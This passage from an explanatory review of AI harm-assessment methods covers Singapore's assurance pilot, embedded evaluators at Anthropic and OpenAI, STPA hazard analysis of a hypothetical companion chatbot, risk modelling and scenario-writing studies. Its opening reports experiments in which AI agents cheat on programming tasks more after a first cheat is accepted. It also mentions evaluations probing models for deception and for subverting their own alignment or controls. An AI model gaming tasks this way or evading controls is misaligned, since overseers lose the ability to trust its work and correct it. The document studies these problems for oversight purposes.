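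Fourteen of the 17 experiments used a single model, all 17 used programming problems, and in most of them Vaid supplied the first cheat. The experiments are good evidence that an accepted cheat causes more cheating in this setting, but a company that wants to know how often its own agents start cheating would still have to look at its own logs.

### Testing products in Singapore

In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and its parent, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with specialist firms to test those applications. The foundation says more than 33 companies from ten industries took part. Its main report on the pilot is *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, and a companion volume contains 17 case studies.

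The testers examined each application in use rather than the underlying model. This matters because, according to TechNode Global, the pilot found that risks often depend on the industry, use, culture, language and organisation. If a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' records before surgery, a general test can measure how many facts the summaries leave out, but it takes someone who knows surgery to recognise that omitting a blood thinner could kill the patient, while omitting an old ankle sprain would hardly matter.

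Participants struggled to narrow a long list of risks down to the tests a particular product needed. The pilot's advice was to involve subject experts throughout the product's life. Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB) reports that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. The testers also needed language models to grade outputs, but the AI Verify Foundation warns that people must design these graders carefully and check them against human judgement. Sometimes a simpler method is enough, such as using ordinary software to check whether a shop's chatbot quoted the right price.

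Firms that let outsiders test their products are probably more careful than average. A problem found in their products may well be worse elsewhere, as with Flyvbjerg's critical cases, but a clean result is no evidence that other firms' products are safe. The pilot was also partly commercial. MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, the government's launch announcement, lists growing the market for third-party testing among the pilot's aims. Participants, many of whom sell testing, unsurprisingly asked for industry standards and an accreditation scheme. Their advice about experts is more persuasive, since following it makes testing slower and harder to automate.

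### Evaluators inside AI companies

The public cannot use some of the most important AI systems, because companies use models internally before releasing them. An observer has to be inside the company to study these systems. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. The evaluators see that material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

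*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff can use Anthropic's internal tools almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic can require redactions to their risk analysis but cannot veto its publication.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This public disagreement suggests that the evaluators can publish conclusions the company may not like.

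The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this and to describe which important evidence it had to leave out. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outside expert might have interpreted it differently, but readers have only METR's interpretation.

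An earlier METR exercise needed far less redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. The comparison is loose because the subjects were different, but deeper access may give evaluators more material that a company wants to keep secret.

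OpenAI followed on 16 November with a pilot involving four outside groups, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

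Their agreements limit what they can publish in several ways:

- OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo cannot publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.
- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

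The rule about employees affects interviews, an ordinary tool of case research. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team ignored a warning, and no document records this. If OpenAI declines to attest to the statement, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it cannot report what the engineer said.

Under Transluce's restriction, if its staff found a dangerous failure in an internal model and could not reproduce it in a released one, the public report would have to omit the failure entirely. The full findings would still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them. But other companies could not learn from the failure the way they can from *Agents of Chaos*, which published its full Discord conversations online.

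Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to do this voluntarily, but concludes that the pilot does not fulfil Altman's promise.

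EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, who says that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. If embedded evaluators published the tests they had used on an internal model, other researchers could run them on the next released model to check whether it fails.

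## Tracing how one system could cause harm

Unlike incident reports and observation, hazard analysis can be done before a system is running, because it requires only a description of the system and of the people and organisations around it.

An early method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), dates from the 1940s. Analysts list a system's components, how each could fail, and the cause and effect of each failure. For a companion chatbot, one entry might concern the filter that detects talk of suicide. The filter could miss a message (the failure) because a teenager used slang (the cause), and the chatbot would continue its cheerful role-play (the effect). An extended version, FMECA, also ranks the failures, usually by how severe, likely and hard to detect they are.

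This works well for parts that break, but some accidents happen when every part works. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft. Its software had to shut down the landing engines at touchdown. When the legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors gave a brief false signal of contact. Engineers expected such signals, but the software's requirements did not mention them. The software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, and the spacecraft crashed, although the legs, sensors and software had all met their specifications. A later tutorial, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025), adds that the safety assessment had relied on failure-based methods such as FMECA and overlooked a missing requirement that the software keep the engines on unless the sensors were showing a landing at that moment.

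### The steps of STPA

Leveson and Thomas developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a four-step method for finding inadequate control as well as broken parts. A controller is anyone or anything that directs something else, such as a manager, a safety filter or a user.

1. Analysts agree on the losses they want to prevent. A loss is damage to anything that the people affected value. The analysts then name the hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. "Aircraft fly too close together" is a hazard, while "the pilot is distracted" is one possible cause of it.
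2. They draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Arrows pointing down are control actions, such as orders, settings and limits. Arrows pointing up are feedback. Each controller also has a process model, meaning its picture of the thing it controls, and this picture can be wrong.
3. They look for circumstances in which each control action would be unsafe. There are four possibilities: the controller does not take the action; it takes the action when it should not; it acts too early, too late or in the wrong order; or it continues for too long or stops too soon.
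4. They work out what could cause each unsafe control action, and what could stop a correct one from having its effect. STPA calls these causal accounts loss scenarios.

The analysts then turn the results into requirements. For a hazard, they simply invert it. For example, the hazard that aircraft get too close to each other becomes the requirement "Aircraft must keep a minimum distance from each other."

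### An illustration with the companion chatbot

The app in this analysis is hypothetical. Suppose it has a language model that plays the companion and a separate crisis filter that reads each message. The filter can interrupt the role-play and show a helpline number. It sends doubtful messages to a queue for a person to read.

After talking to users, parents and staff, the analysts settle on three losses: a user's death or injury (L1), a user's loss of human relationships (L2) and a user's loss of privacy (L3). They name three hazards:

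- H1: A user in danger of self-harm gets no offer of human help (L1).
- H2: The app takes the place of a user's time with other people (L2).
- H3: People with no right to do so can read private conversations (L3).

Next they draw the control structure, which looks like this as a table:

| Controller | Control action | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Sets budgets, duties and launch dates for the teams | Monthly figures on use and complaints |
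| Safety team | Sets the score at which the crisis filter reacts | Reports on the queue of doubtful messages |
| Crisis filter | Interrupts the role-play and shows the helpline | The user's latest message |
| Language model | Replies and invites the user to continue | The conversation so far |

The table already shows that no controller receives any information about the user's life away from the app, which is a problem for H2. A teenager who has stopped seeing friends looks like a satisfied customer in the monthly figures, so nobody at the company would know to intervene.

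For the third step, the analysts take one control action, showing the helpline, and go through the four possibilities. Each of these can lead to H1:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not taken | The filter does not show the helpline when a user writes that she plans to hurt herself |
| Taken wrongly | The filter shows the helpline whenever a user quotes sad lyrics, so she learns to dismiss it |
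| Wrong timing | The filter shows the helpline only after the model has answered several alarming messages in character |
| Wrong duration | The filter removes the helpline and lets the role-play resume as soon as the user types "I'm fine" |

A full entry names the controller, the type, the control action, the context and the hazard. Not every control action can go wrong in all four ways. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026), which adapts STPA to psychological harm, acknowledges this but has analysts check all four so that they do not overlook a cause.

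In the fourth step, the analysts look for reasons why a user in danger might not get the helpline. Thomas sorts causes by where in the control loop the problem lies:

- Controller: The filter gives the message a low score because its developers trained it on adults' plain statements, and the user wrote in slang.
- Feedback: The filter receives one message at a time, and the user's plan becomes clear only over ten.
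- Control path: The filter orders the interruption, but an old version of the phone app cannot display it.
- Controlled process: The app receives the order but finishes the current role-play scene before it shows anything.

These causes are all technical, but there is an organisational one a level higher. The safety team is supposed to make the filter more sensitive if it misses crises, but the team never hears about the misses. The safety team and customer support each believe that the other reads the queue of doubtful messages, and management has assigned the job to neither. A message such as "won't be here monday" can sit in the queue for weeks even though no component has failed. The analysts would therefore add a requirement that a named team read the queue within a set time and report to the safety team.

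Thomas designed this way of sorting causes because users found the earlier, looser version of the fourth step ad hoc. The tutorial reports that in every application, including projects in aviation, space and nuclear power, it revealed critical causes that people had overlooked, but that it takes longer to teach. These results come from the method's developer, so independent trials would be more convincing.

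### Storyboards, sepsis and insulin

People have only recently begun to apply STPA to frontier AI, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried it on three AI systems of different kinds:

- a linear regression model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies
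- a reinforcement learning algorithm, under development in Canada, that sets insulin doses in an artificial pancreas
- text-to-image models that artists use to make storyboards for videos

Only the third involves generative AI. To learn about it, the lead author interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15 participants. They included experts who develop such models and artists who use them, and they described their work and what they valued. The lead author then did the analysis, with comments from colleagues.

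The analysis of the storyboard case included six losses: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. A bad storyboard is unlikely to kill anyone, so none of these would appear in a typical list for an aircraft except perhaps the last. Rismani and colleagues analysed three stages separately:

| Stage | Hazards | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | Poor pairs of text and images; harmful content; lack of diverse representation | 22 |
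| Combining the model with filters in a product | Image does not match the prompt; no image; unsafe image | 16 |
| Making a video for a client | Artist cannot make the video; video does not meet the client's requirements; video spreads false and harmful information | 9 |

Many of the possible causes were problems of coordination between teams. A responsible-AI team with too many reviews might deliver its requirements late, and the product team would then go ahead with old filters designed for another use. In the product stage, the product team received no feedback from the filter that checks finished images. These findings are weaker than observed failures because the researchers had to assume how a typical company divides the work, but they show where such a company should look for problems.

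Some of the hazards were well known, such as sexual images of people who never consented. At least one was new to the researchers: filters that block English words might influence how vocabulary changes. Testing an image model would probably not have revealed this hazard.

The sepsis case shows most clearly why the analysis has to include users. An audit of the model alone could find its accuracy acceptable, but a baby could still die because a doctor trusted an incorrect alarm or misunderstood a correct one. The direction of control can also change. Doctors control the alarm if they may ignore it, but the software constrains them if the hospital requires them to act on it. A generative assistant could likewise constrain employees who have to follow its advice.

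Rismani and colleagues report that people who build machine learning products can find STPA's terminology and concepts hard to follow. Those who worked on generative models also had little insight into, or control over, what a model had learned, so drawing a boundary around the model alone was not very useful. The researchers wrote a more accessible guideline, called process-oriented hazard analysis for AI systems (PHASE). It adds social harms to the losses considered, lets a component switch between controlling and being controlled, and covers abilities that change after an update. They tested it with graduate students and in workshops and tutorials, so it is unclear whether a product team working to a deadline would use it.

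### Adding probabilities

STPA lists ways a system could cause harm but does not estimate how likely they are. Risk modelling does both. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines it as building causal scenarios from hazard to harm and estimating the likelihood and severity of each. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for it. The scenarios can come from STPA or from older tools such as fault trees and event trees. A fault tree works backwards from a harm to the combinations of events that could produce it, and an event tree works forwards from one event, branching wherever a safeguard may succeed or fail.

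Touzet and colleagues argue that AI developers often measure only what a model can do, which is only one input to a risk estimate. For example, a test may show that a chatbot can write a persuasive argument against calling a helpline. Estimating the risk also requires considering how often users are in danger, whether the safeguards work, and what happens if they don't.

For the companion chatbot, a simple chain could look like this, where the vertical bar means "given that":

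P(harm) = P(crisis) × P(filter misses it | crisis) × P(second check misses it | filter missed it) × P(harm | both missed it)

Suppose that the app has 2 million users and that one in 1,000 sends a crisis message in a given month. The filter misses 10% of these messages. A second program rereads all conversations overnight and also misses 10%. One in 20 of the users whom both programs miss comes to harm. If the two programs' mistakes have nothing to do with each other, the expected number of users harmed per month is:

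2,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1

But the developers may have trained both programs on the same examples, so that slang that defeats one usually defeats the other. Of the 2,000 crisis messages, the filter misses 200. Suppose the second program misses 120 of those and 80 of the other 1,800. It still misses 10% overall, so its test results look exactly as they did before. Yet it now misses 60% of the messages for which it was the last safeguard:

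2,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 6

The expected harm is six times as high, and testing the two programs separately would not reveal this. Multiplying the programs' overall failure rates is correct only if the failures are independent.

Leveson and Thomas describe a real aviation case in which a manufacturer had calculated that its lithium-ion battery cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system for removing smoke, but it failed when the crew needed it because the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered it.

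Modellers can represent such connections with a Bayesian network or a copula. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which each event has a probability that depends on the events leading to it. A copula is a function that describes how several uncertain quantities vary together, without assuming that one causes another. Both methods require someone to suspect the connection first, and a diagram of the whole system is useful for noticing it.

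Estimating the probabilities is a bigger problem. There is little historical data on AI, so modellers often ask experts, preferably through a structured procedure such as the Delphi method, in which a panel revises its anonymous estimates over several rounds. Even careful experts will disagree. If their estimates range from 10% to 60% for the second program's failure rate after the filter misses, and from 1% to 10% for the chance of harm, the chatbot model gives a result between 0.2 and 12 users harmed a month. A manager who saw only "1" would think the estimate was more precise than it is. Touzet and colleagues warn against giving numbers too much weight because they look exact, and recommend reporting how confident the experts are.

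Leveson and Thomas raise the more basic objection that probabilities suit events that follow a stable statistical pattern, and the behaviour of software and people does not. A filter that cannot recognise a certain slang term may miss it every time, and next month teenagers may use a different term. Touzet and colleagues would treat the probability as a degree of belief and update it as evidence arrives. Such an estimate seems good enough for deciding what to fix first. In the example, it would lead the company to train the second program on different data. It is a poor basis for assuring parents that the app is safe, and some industries do not accept such estimates as evidence of safety. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, does not use probabilistic assessments for certification because nobody can verify them. Nuclear regulators use them, but also require proof that a plant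 can survive certain severe accidents, however unlikely.

### Labour, judgement and boundaries

The main advantage of STPA is that it traces each loss to a hazard, then to an unsafe control action, a cause, and a person or team who can act on it. After a misdiagnosis in the sepsis case, investigators could check whether the trouble began with missing data, a badly trained model, a doctor who misunderstood the alarm, or several of these together. The incident codes of Li and colleagues do not allow this kind of tracing, since a label such as "hallucination" does not identify who should have caught the mistake.

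This takes a lot of work. In the storyboard study, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the three stages, or 30 to 36 hours in total, not counting the interviews and the workshop. The three stages produced 47 unsafe control actions. The PHASE guideline suggests that analysts can typically find two to five causes for each, which would mean 94 to 235 causes to describe and revisit whenever the product changes.

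Leveson and Thomas say that in comparisons STPA found everything that older methods found and more, at much lower cost. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) calls STPA labour-intensive and treats cost as the main obstacle to its spread. Both could be right, because a method that is cheap for an aircraft manufacturer may be expensive for a small company that updates its app every week. Language models could reduce the work. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tried this with an early version of ChatGPT and found it too unreliable to use alone, but repeated exchanges between it and human experts showed promise.

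The results also depend on the analyst, who decides what counts as a loss and which people to include in the diagram. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that a careless analyst can leave out the social factors. They argue that an explicit list of losses at least makes an omission visible, but only a reader who already has the missing loss in mind would notice it. Their better suggestion is to have several analysts with different backgrounds work on the same system and compare their lists. They did not do this in their study, so it does not show how closely two lists would agree.

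Some relationships, such as the shared decisions and social influence that Rismani and colleagues mention, are also hard to represent in a diagram of control and feedback. For example, a companion chatbot and a lonely user influence each other over months, and calling one the controller and the other the controlled process leaves out much of what matters in their relationship.

Finally, someone has to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas advise including the parts that its designers can at least partly control. This is difficult for a general-purpose product. Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague to tell who could prevent what, so they limited the last stage to one artist making one video. An analysis of the chatbot can still include harm to people outside the boundary, such as a user's friends. But it cannot show what happens to a school where half the pupils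 use companion chatbots from five rival companies, each of which meets all its own safety requirements, because no single company controls that outcome.

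## Scenarios written by users, citizens and professionals

In scenario writing, researchers ask users, citizens and professionals to write short stories about life with a technology a few years from now, and then search the stories for harms. The stories can cover situations that no company controls. A pupil, parent or teacher, for example, can imagine in some detail what would happen if half the pupils at their school used companion chatbots.

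Barnett and colleagues found 59 papers from about a decade for their review of scenario methods in computing, few for such a large field. The work they cite ranges from children's programmable devices to tracking data in American college sports and audio fictions about screen readers. The word "scenario" also covers different practices. Li and colleagues wrote stories about the fictional chatbot Waso themselves and asked people to react to them, whereas in other projects the participants write the stories. A paper that describes its method only as "scenarios" therefore leaves out details such as who wrote them, what the writers knew beforehand and how the stories were used to produce a list of risks.

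### From a briefing to a list of impacts

*Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) used an online survey to collect scenarios about generative AI in the news from people living in the European Union. Participants first read a briefing on what generative AI can do, its limitations (accuracy, attribution and bias) and current trends. The researchers then asked them to write a story of about 300 words on how the technology could create risks or negative impacts for the news environment in five years. The story needed a setting in the writer's own society, characters with motives, and a plot that led to some impact.

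A longer time horizon allows more possible futures. After five years, people may have formed new habits around a technology, but a writer can still set the story in a familiar town with familiar jobs. The researchers told participants that a good story is creative, specific, believable and plausible, and paid a £2 bonus for stories in the best tenth.

To make sure that people had written the stories, they also blocked pasting into the text box and set a minimum of 1,000 characters. Afterwards they looked for four warning signs: a positive result from an AI-detection program, a story finished in under 20 minutes, instructions read in under two minutes, and a plot that resembled ChatGPT's usual answers to the same prompt. They removed any story with at least two of these signs. Of 156 stories, 20 were off topic and 17 looked machine-written, leaving 119.

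To code the stories, two of the researchers independently read the same 30, marked each passage that described an impact and then agreed on a common coding scheme. One of them coded the other 89, adding categories as new impacts appeared, and all three researchers discussed the results. In one story, for example, the news app InfoSift keeps confirming what its readers already believe until friends and relatives fall out. A coder can label this "polarization" and file it under the theme of social cohesion. The researchers did not report how often the two coders had agreed before they discussed their coding.

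Other people can also rate the scenarios. Kieslich and colleagues only proposed this for future work, but *Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) had raters judge, on scales from 1 to 5, how severe a scenario was, how plausible it was, how many people such harms could affect and how specific the risk was to vulnerable groups. A scenario is plausible here if one could reasonably conclude that it may happen. This is a much weaker standard than likelihood, since a plausible harm can still be rare.

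### Generative AI in the news

The 119 writers in the news study were 35 news consumers, 41 content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and 43 people working in information technology, whom the researchers call technology developers. Kieslich and colleagues found 50 specific impacts in the writers' stories and grouped them into ten themes. Worries about the quality of journalism appeared in nearly every story. Job losses, fake news and polarization were also common.

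According to the published list, only nine of the 50 impacts appeared in all three groups' stories, while 20 appeared in only one group's:

| Group | Impacts that only this group raised | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| News consumers | 11 | Mental harm, media fatigue, loss of orientation |
| Content creators | 4 | Blurred line between journalism and advertising, information chaos |
| Technology developers | 5 | Loss of control over AI, hacking, threats to freedom of expression |

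Kieslich and colleagues attribute such differences to the groups' roles and conclude that an assessment should include people with different kinds of expertise. That is good advice, but the list is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because small groups differ by chance. Suppose that 3% of people in every group would think of a certain impact. The probability that at least one of the 35 consumers mentions it is

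1 − 0.97^35 ≈ 0.66

and the same calculation gives 0.71 for the creators and 0.73 for the developers. All three groups would mention it only about 34% of the time (0.66 × 0.71 × 0.73). Two times in three, the impact would be missing from at least one group's stories although the groups did not differ at all.

The instructions also made the groups' scenarios differ. Each participant had to choose a main character from their own group, because people in a trial run had struggled to imagine characters they knew little about. Consumers wrote more about addiction and mental illness, but they were also the only ones who had to write about a consumer. To separate the effect of the writer's group from that of the character's, the researchers could have asked some developers to write about consumers.

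Earlier taxonomies of language models and image generators concentrated on consumers and society. Kieslich and colleagues say that their stories added media workers' economic situation and the moral compromises they face. In one, a journalist called Alejandro has to choose between an unreliable AI tool and research that would take much longer. Expert workshops that the researchers cite had already listed labour and creativity, but the stories add new detail about how the harm comes about. An editor who reads about Alejandro can see that a rule against careless use of AI will not help much if the deadlines stay the same.

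None of the stories mentioned the environmental harm caused by AI, which experts routinely include. Kieslich and colleagues suggest this is partly because the harm gets little attention from citizens and in public debate, and partly because the prompt directed writers towards the media. They therefore recommend using scenario writing alongside expert assessment.

After finishing their stories, participants were asked what could reduce the risks and who should be responsible. Asking who is responsible makes the answers more useful, because "check the facts" could mean that newspapers must hire checkers or that readers must check for themselves. The developers favoured technical fixes and collaboration with journalists. Content creators often asked for copyright protection, though the published list includes copyright problems only for the consumers' stories. A researcher who collected only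 the stories would have missed how much copyright mattered to the creators.

Some proposals went beyond what the researchers had seen in the debate about the EU's AI Act. One would let only vetted people use generative AI, and another would create an oversight body with members from companies and civil society. Many characters in the stories organised protests or public campaigns, whereas the Act concentrates on individual rights and does little to support collective action.

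### What people expect from personal chatbots

The prompt in the news study asked only for harms. *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024) reports a second survey, which let people in the United States decide whether the effects of personal chatbots would be good or bad. The researchers recruited 135 participants and removed 15 stories that were off topic. Another 14 participants withdrew after the researchers asked whether an AI had written their stories. The remaining 106 had also explained why the impacts they described mattered to them.

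| Impact | On individuals | On society |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 47 stories (44%) | 5 stories (5%) |
| Undesirable | 40 stories (38%) | 26 stories (25%) |

Some stories fall into more than one cell. The writers imagined chatbots that saved time, gave shy people confidence and kept depressed people company. They also imagined users who lost their creativity, their jobs or the habit of talking to other people. For society, they described unemployment, misinformation and dependence on a few large companies. Kieslich and colleagues see a conflict when people expect the technology to benefit them but harm everyone else, because they will use it anyway and it is unclear who will deal with the harm.

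Most of these writers worried about how people, employers and companies would use a working chatbot, not that it would malfunction. A safety test of the model would miss most of these risks, just as it would miss the displaced friendships in the companion chatbot example.

Kieslich and colleagues consider "humanness" the impact most clearly missing from earlier assessments. Some participants asked what remains distinctively human when a machine's words are indistinguishable from a person's, and which activities people should keep for themselves. Earlier lists may have left this out because it is hard to imagine a test or threshold for it. Kieslich and colleagues also highlight rare answers. One participant expected people to abandon religion, another expected the birth rate to fall, and a third thought chatbots could help people with ADHD get through the day. The researchers suggest following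 up on these answers with the people concerned, such as religious communities and patients.

White participants were more likely than others to describe undesirable impacts (59% compared with 44%), the only statistically significant difference between groups. This surprised the researchers, because AI systems have often discriminated against people of colour. They call the result exploratory, but it may simply be due to chance. Neither of their two statistical models was significant as a whole, and each tested nine characteristics, so they could expect about one of the 18 tests to be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

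### Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning

Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger have turned these studies into a general method called scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE). Its main product is written stories about people using the technology and the impacts it could have that nobody has yet recorded. In a survey or a workshop, each participant reads a briefing, writes a story alone and then reflects on it, for example by explaining the values behind it or judging a proposed law. Because participants write alone, talkative ones cannot take over.

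Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024), in *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI*, explain what they think is wrong with existing impact assessments:

- Companies often assess their own products, and may select the risks that disrupt their business least.
- Experts can overlook harms outside their own experience.
- Assessors prefer what they can count, although some impacts, such as those on human rights, are hard to measure.
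- EU law asks only for known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks.

The journal version, *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026), applies the method to systemic risk assessments. It calls on policymakers and companies to go beyond checklists, provides a practical guide and responds to possible objections.

The results offer only modest support for the researchers' claim that the method can identify "unknown unknowns", meaning risks that nobody has thought to look for. Most of the 50 news impacts were familiar in 2023, and humanness, though unusual in a risk assessment, is an old philosophical question. The stories are better at connecting familiar harms to one another, as when an editor's need to save money leads to unchecked AI articles, then to errors, and finally to readers who believe nothing.

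They also warn that SSE can be expensive because a broad assessment needs many paid writers, but reading and coding the stories takes far more money and patience than paying for them. At £11 each, the 156 news stories cost about £1,700 before bonuses and fees. If one person in 100 would think of a certain risk, 119 randomly chosen writers have about a 70% chance of producing at least one story about it, and 300 writers have a 95% chance. The additional 181 stories would cost about £2,000.

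Collecting more stories will not help if the people who know about a risk are not among the writers. Both surveys used the online panel Prolific, which excludes people who are rarely online. In the news study, 89% of the final participants were White and 71% had a university degree. Kieslich and colleagues recommend working directly with marginalised groups but accept that some will be unable or unwilling to take part. They also acknowledge that the method does not produce the standardised numbers that companies and standards bodies prefer.

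### Testing a rule with paired stories

In the news study, Kieslich and colleagues asked participants whether their stories would have changed under a rule in the draft AI Act that would require people to disclose when they had used generative AI to create content. The most common answer in every group was that the rule would be highly effective. But 29% of the content creators who answered thought it would do nothing, compared with 18% of the developers and 15% of the consumers. The sceptics argued that readers would ignore the labels, that authorities could not enforce the rule, and that people who spread disinformation would simply break it. Others compared the labels to the warnings on cigarette packets, which work for only some smokers.

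Barnett and colleagues tested the transparency rule, which had become Article 50 in the final Act, more systematically. They used GPT-4 (the gpt-4-turbo model available in February 2024, now far behind current models) to write three stories for each of the 50 impacts from the news study, all set in the United States in 2029. They then gave it the text of Article 50, told it that the law was in force and had it rewrite each story accordingly, producing 150 pairs of original and rewritten stories.

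Two of the researchers checked whether each story depicted the intended impact. They dropped 11 impacts that GPT-4 could not depict reliably, which left 39 impacts and 117 pairs. For physical harm, one of the 11, human writers had described suicides, but GPT-4 kept writing about anxiety and paranoia. It also failed to depict discrimination, possibly because of its safety training. Newer models might be able to depict more of these impacts. Fröhling and colleagues (2026) now use simulated agents to trace the long-term consequences of AI systems.

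The researchers recruited 249 people in the United States and excluded 15 who failed attention checks. The remaining 234 rated the pairs, with six people rating each one. Half saw the original story first and half saw the rewritten one first. On the scale from 1 to 5, the average severity was 3.66 for the originals and 0.38 lower for the rewritten versions. Raters also thought the harms in the rewritten versions would affect somewhat fewer people. Plausibility was high (3.94) and fell by only 0.03 points. Barnett and colleagues call this drop statistically significant, but it is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

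The perceived benefit varied by theme:

| Theme | Change in severity |
|---|---|
| Legal rights | −0.89 |
| Autonomy | −0.72 |
| Labour | −0.63 |
| Political | −0.56 |
| Well-being | −0.44 |
| Trustworthiness | −0.36 |
| Media quality | −0.34 |
| Education, security, social cohesion | No significant change |

The figure for legal rights comes from only three pairs of stories, all about copyright, and 18 sets of ratings. Education and security had 36 sets each, so the study might have missed a moderate effect there. The law may also have a side effect, since raters found media fatigue slightly more severe with it than without it, perhaps because labels give tired readers one more thing to think about. This result also comes from a small sample.

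These ratings measure what people think of two stories, so they are evidence about the law only if GPT-4 correctly predicted its effects. In one original, an AI news generator invents a scandal and a politician drops out of the race. In the rewritten version, the article carries a label and all the readers pay attention to the fact-checkers. The sceptical content creators had questioned whether readers would behave like this. The raters could only confirm that a world in which labels work is better than one without them. Similarly, labels on AI-written articles can protect journalists' jobs only if readers or employers then prefer articles by humans, and GPT-4 can write that preference into a story without evidence for it.

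The design probably also made the law look effective. A model asked to rewrite a story in light of a law will tend to show the law having an effect. The raters knew that the second story was a new version of the first, so they had a reason to look for a difference. A third version, rewritten around a law unrelated to the harm, such as a rule about the size of newspaper pages, would have been a useful control. If severity ratings had also fallen for that version, part of the effect would have come from the rewriting.

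Barnett and colleagues present the method as an inexpensive first step before pilot schemes and experiments, and it seems suited to that role. Lawmakers can use it to see which harms people expect a rule to leave unchanged, and they can check the assumptions in the stories. To find out whether labels change what people believe, though, researchers would have to show labelled and unlabelled articles to real readers.

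### Stories and media tropes

People who write about the future of AI have read news stories and watched films about it, so their scenarios may mostly repeat what journalists and screenwriters have told them. The news study provides some evidence for this objection. Disinformation and job losses appeared in all three groups' stories, which Kieslich and colleagues say is unsurprising because both are prominent in public debate. They explain the absence of environmental costs similarly. Many of the stories also had a stock hero, the brave investigative journalist.

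The briefing may have had as much influence as the media. It named accuracy, attribution and bias as limitations of generative AI, and all three became categories in the final list. Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that biased instructions can produce biased stories. They could measure this effect by giving half the writers a briefing that omits the limitations.

Optimistic stories may be even more prone to cliché. At a workshop on AI futures held by SCRIPTS, a Berlin research cluster, a science fiction expert who guided the utopian group recalled that positive visions at earlier workshops had often relied on clichés such as flying cars and household robots, or on unrealistic ideas about human nature.

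In *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that some of the scenarios may be unrealistic, but argue that the hopes and fears behind them are real and that the stories show assessors where to look first. They also say that writers seem to add their own thoughts and experiences to familiar themes such as unemployment.

The first part of this reply is true, but it concerns what citizens fear rather than what could happen. A government that wants to know about those fears can use the stories as they are. Someone looking for risks needs the feared events to be possible, and a sincere fear may come from a film. The claim that stories show where to look is stronger, because a list of places to look can be useful even if some are false leads. But it helps only if the list includes places that newspapers have not already pointed out.

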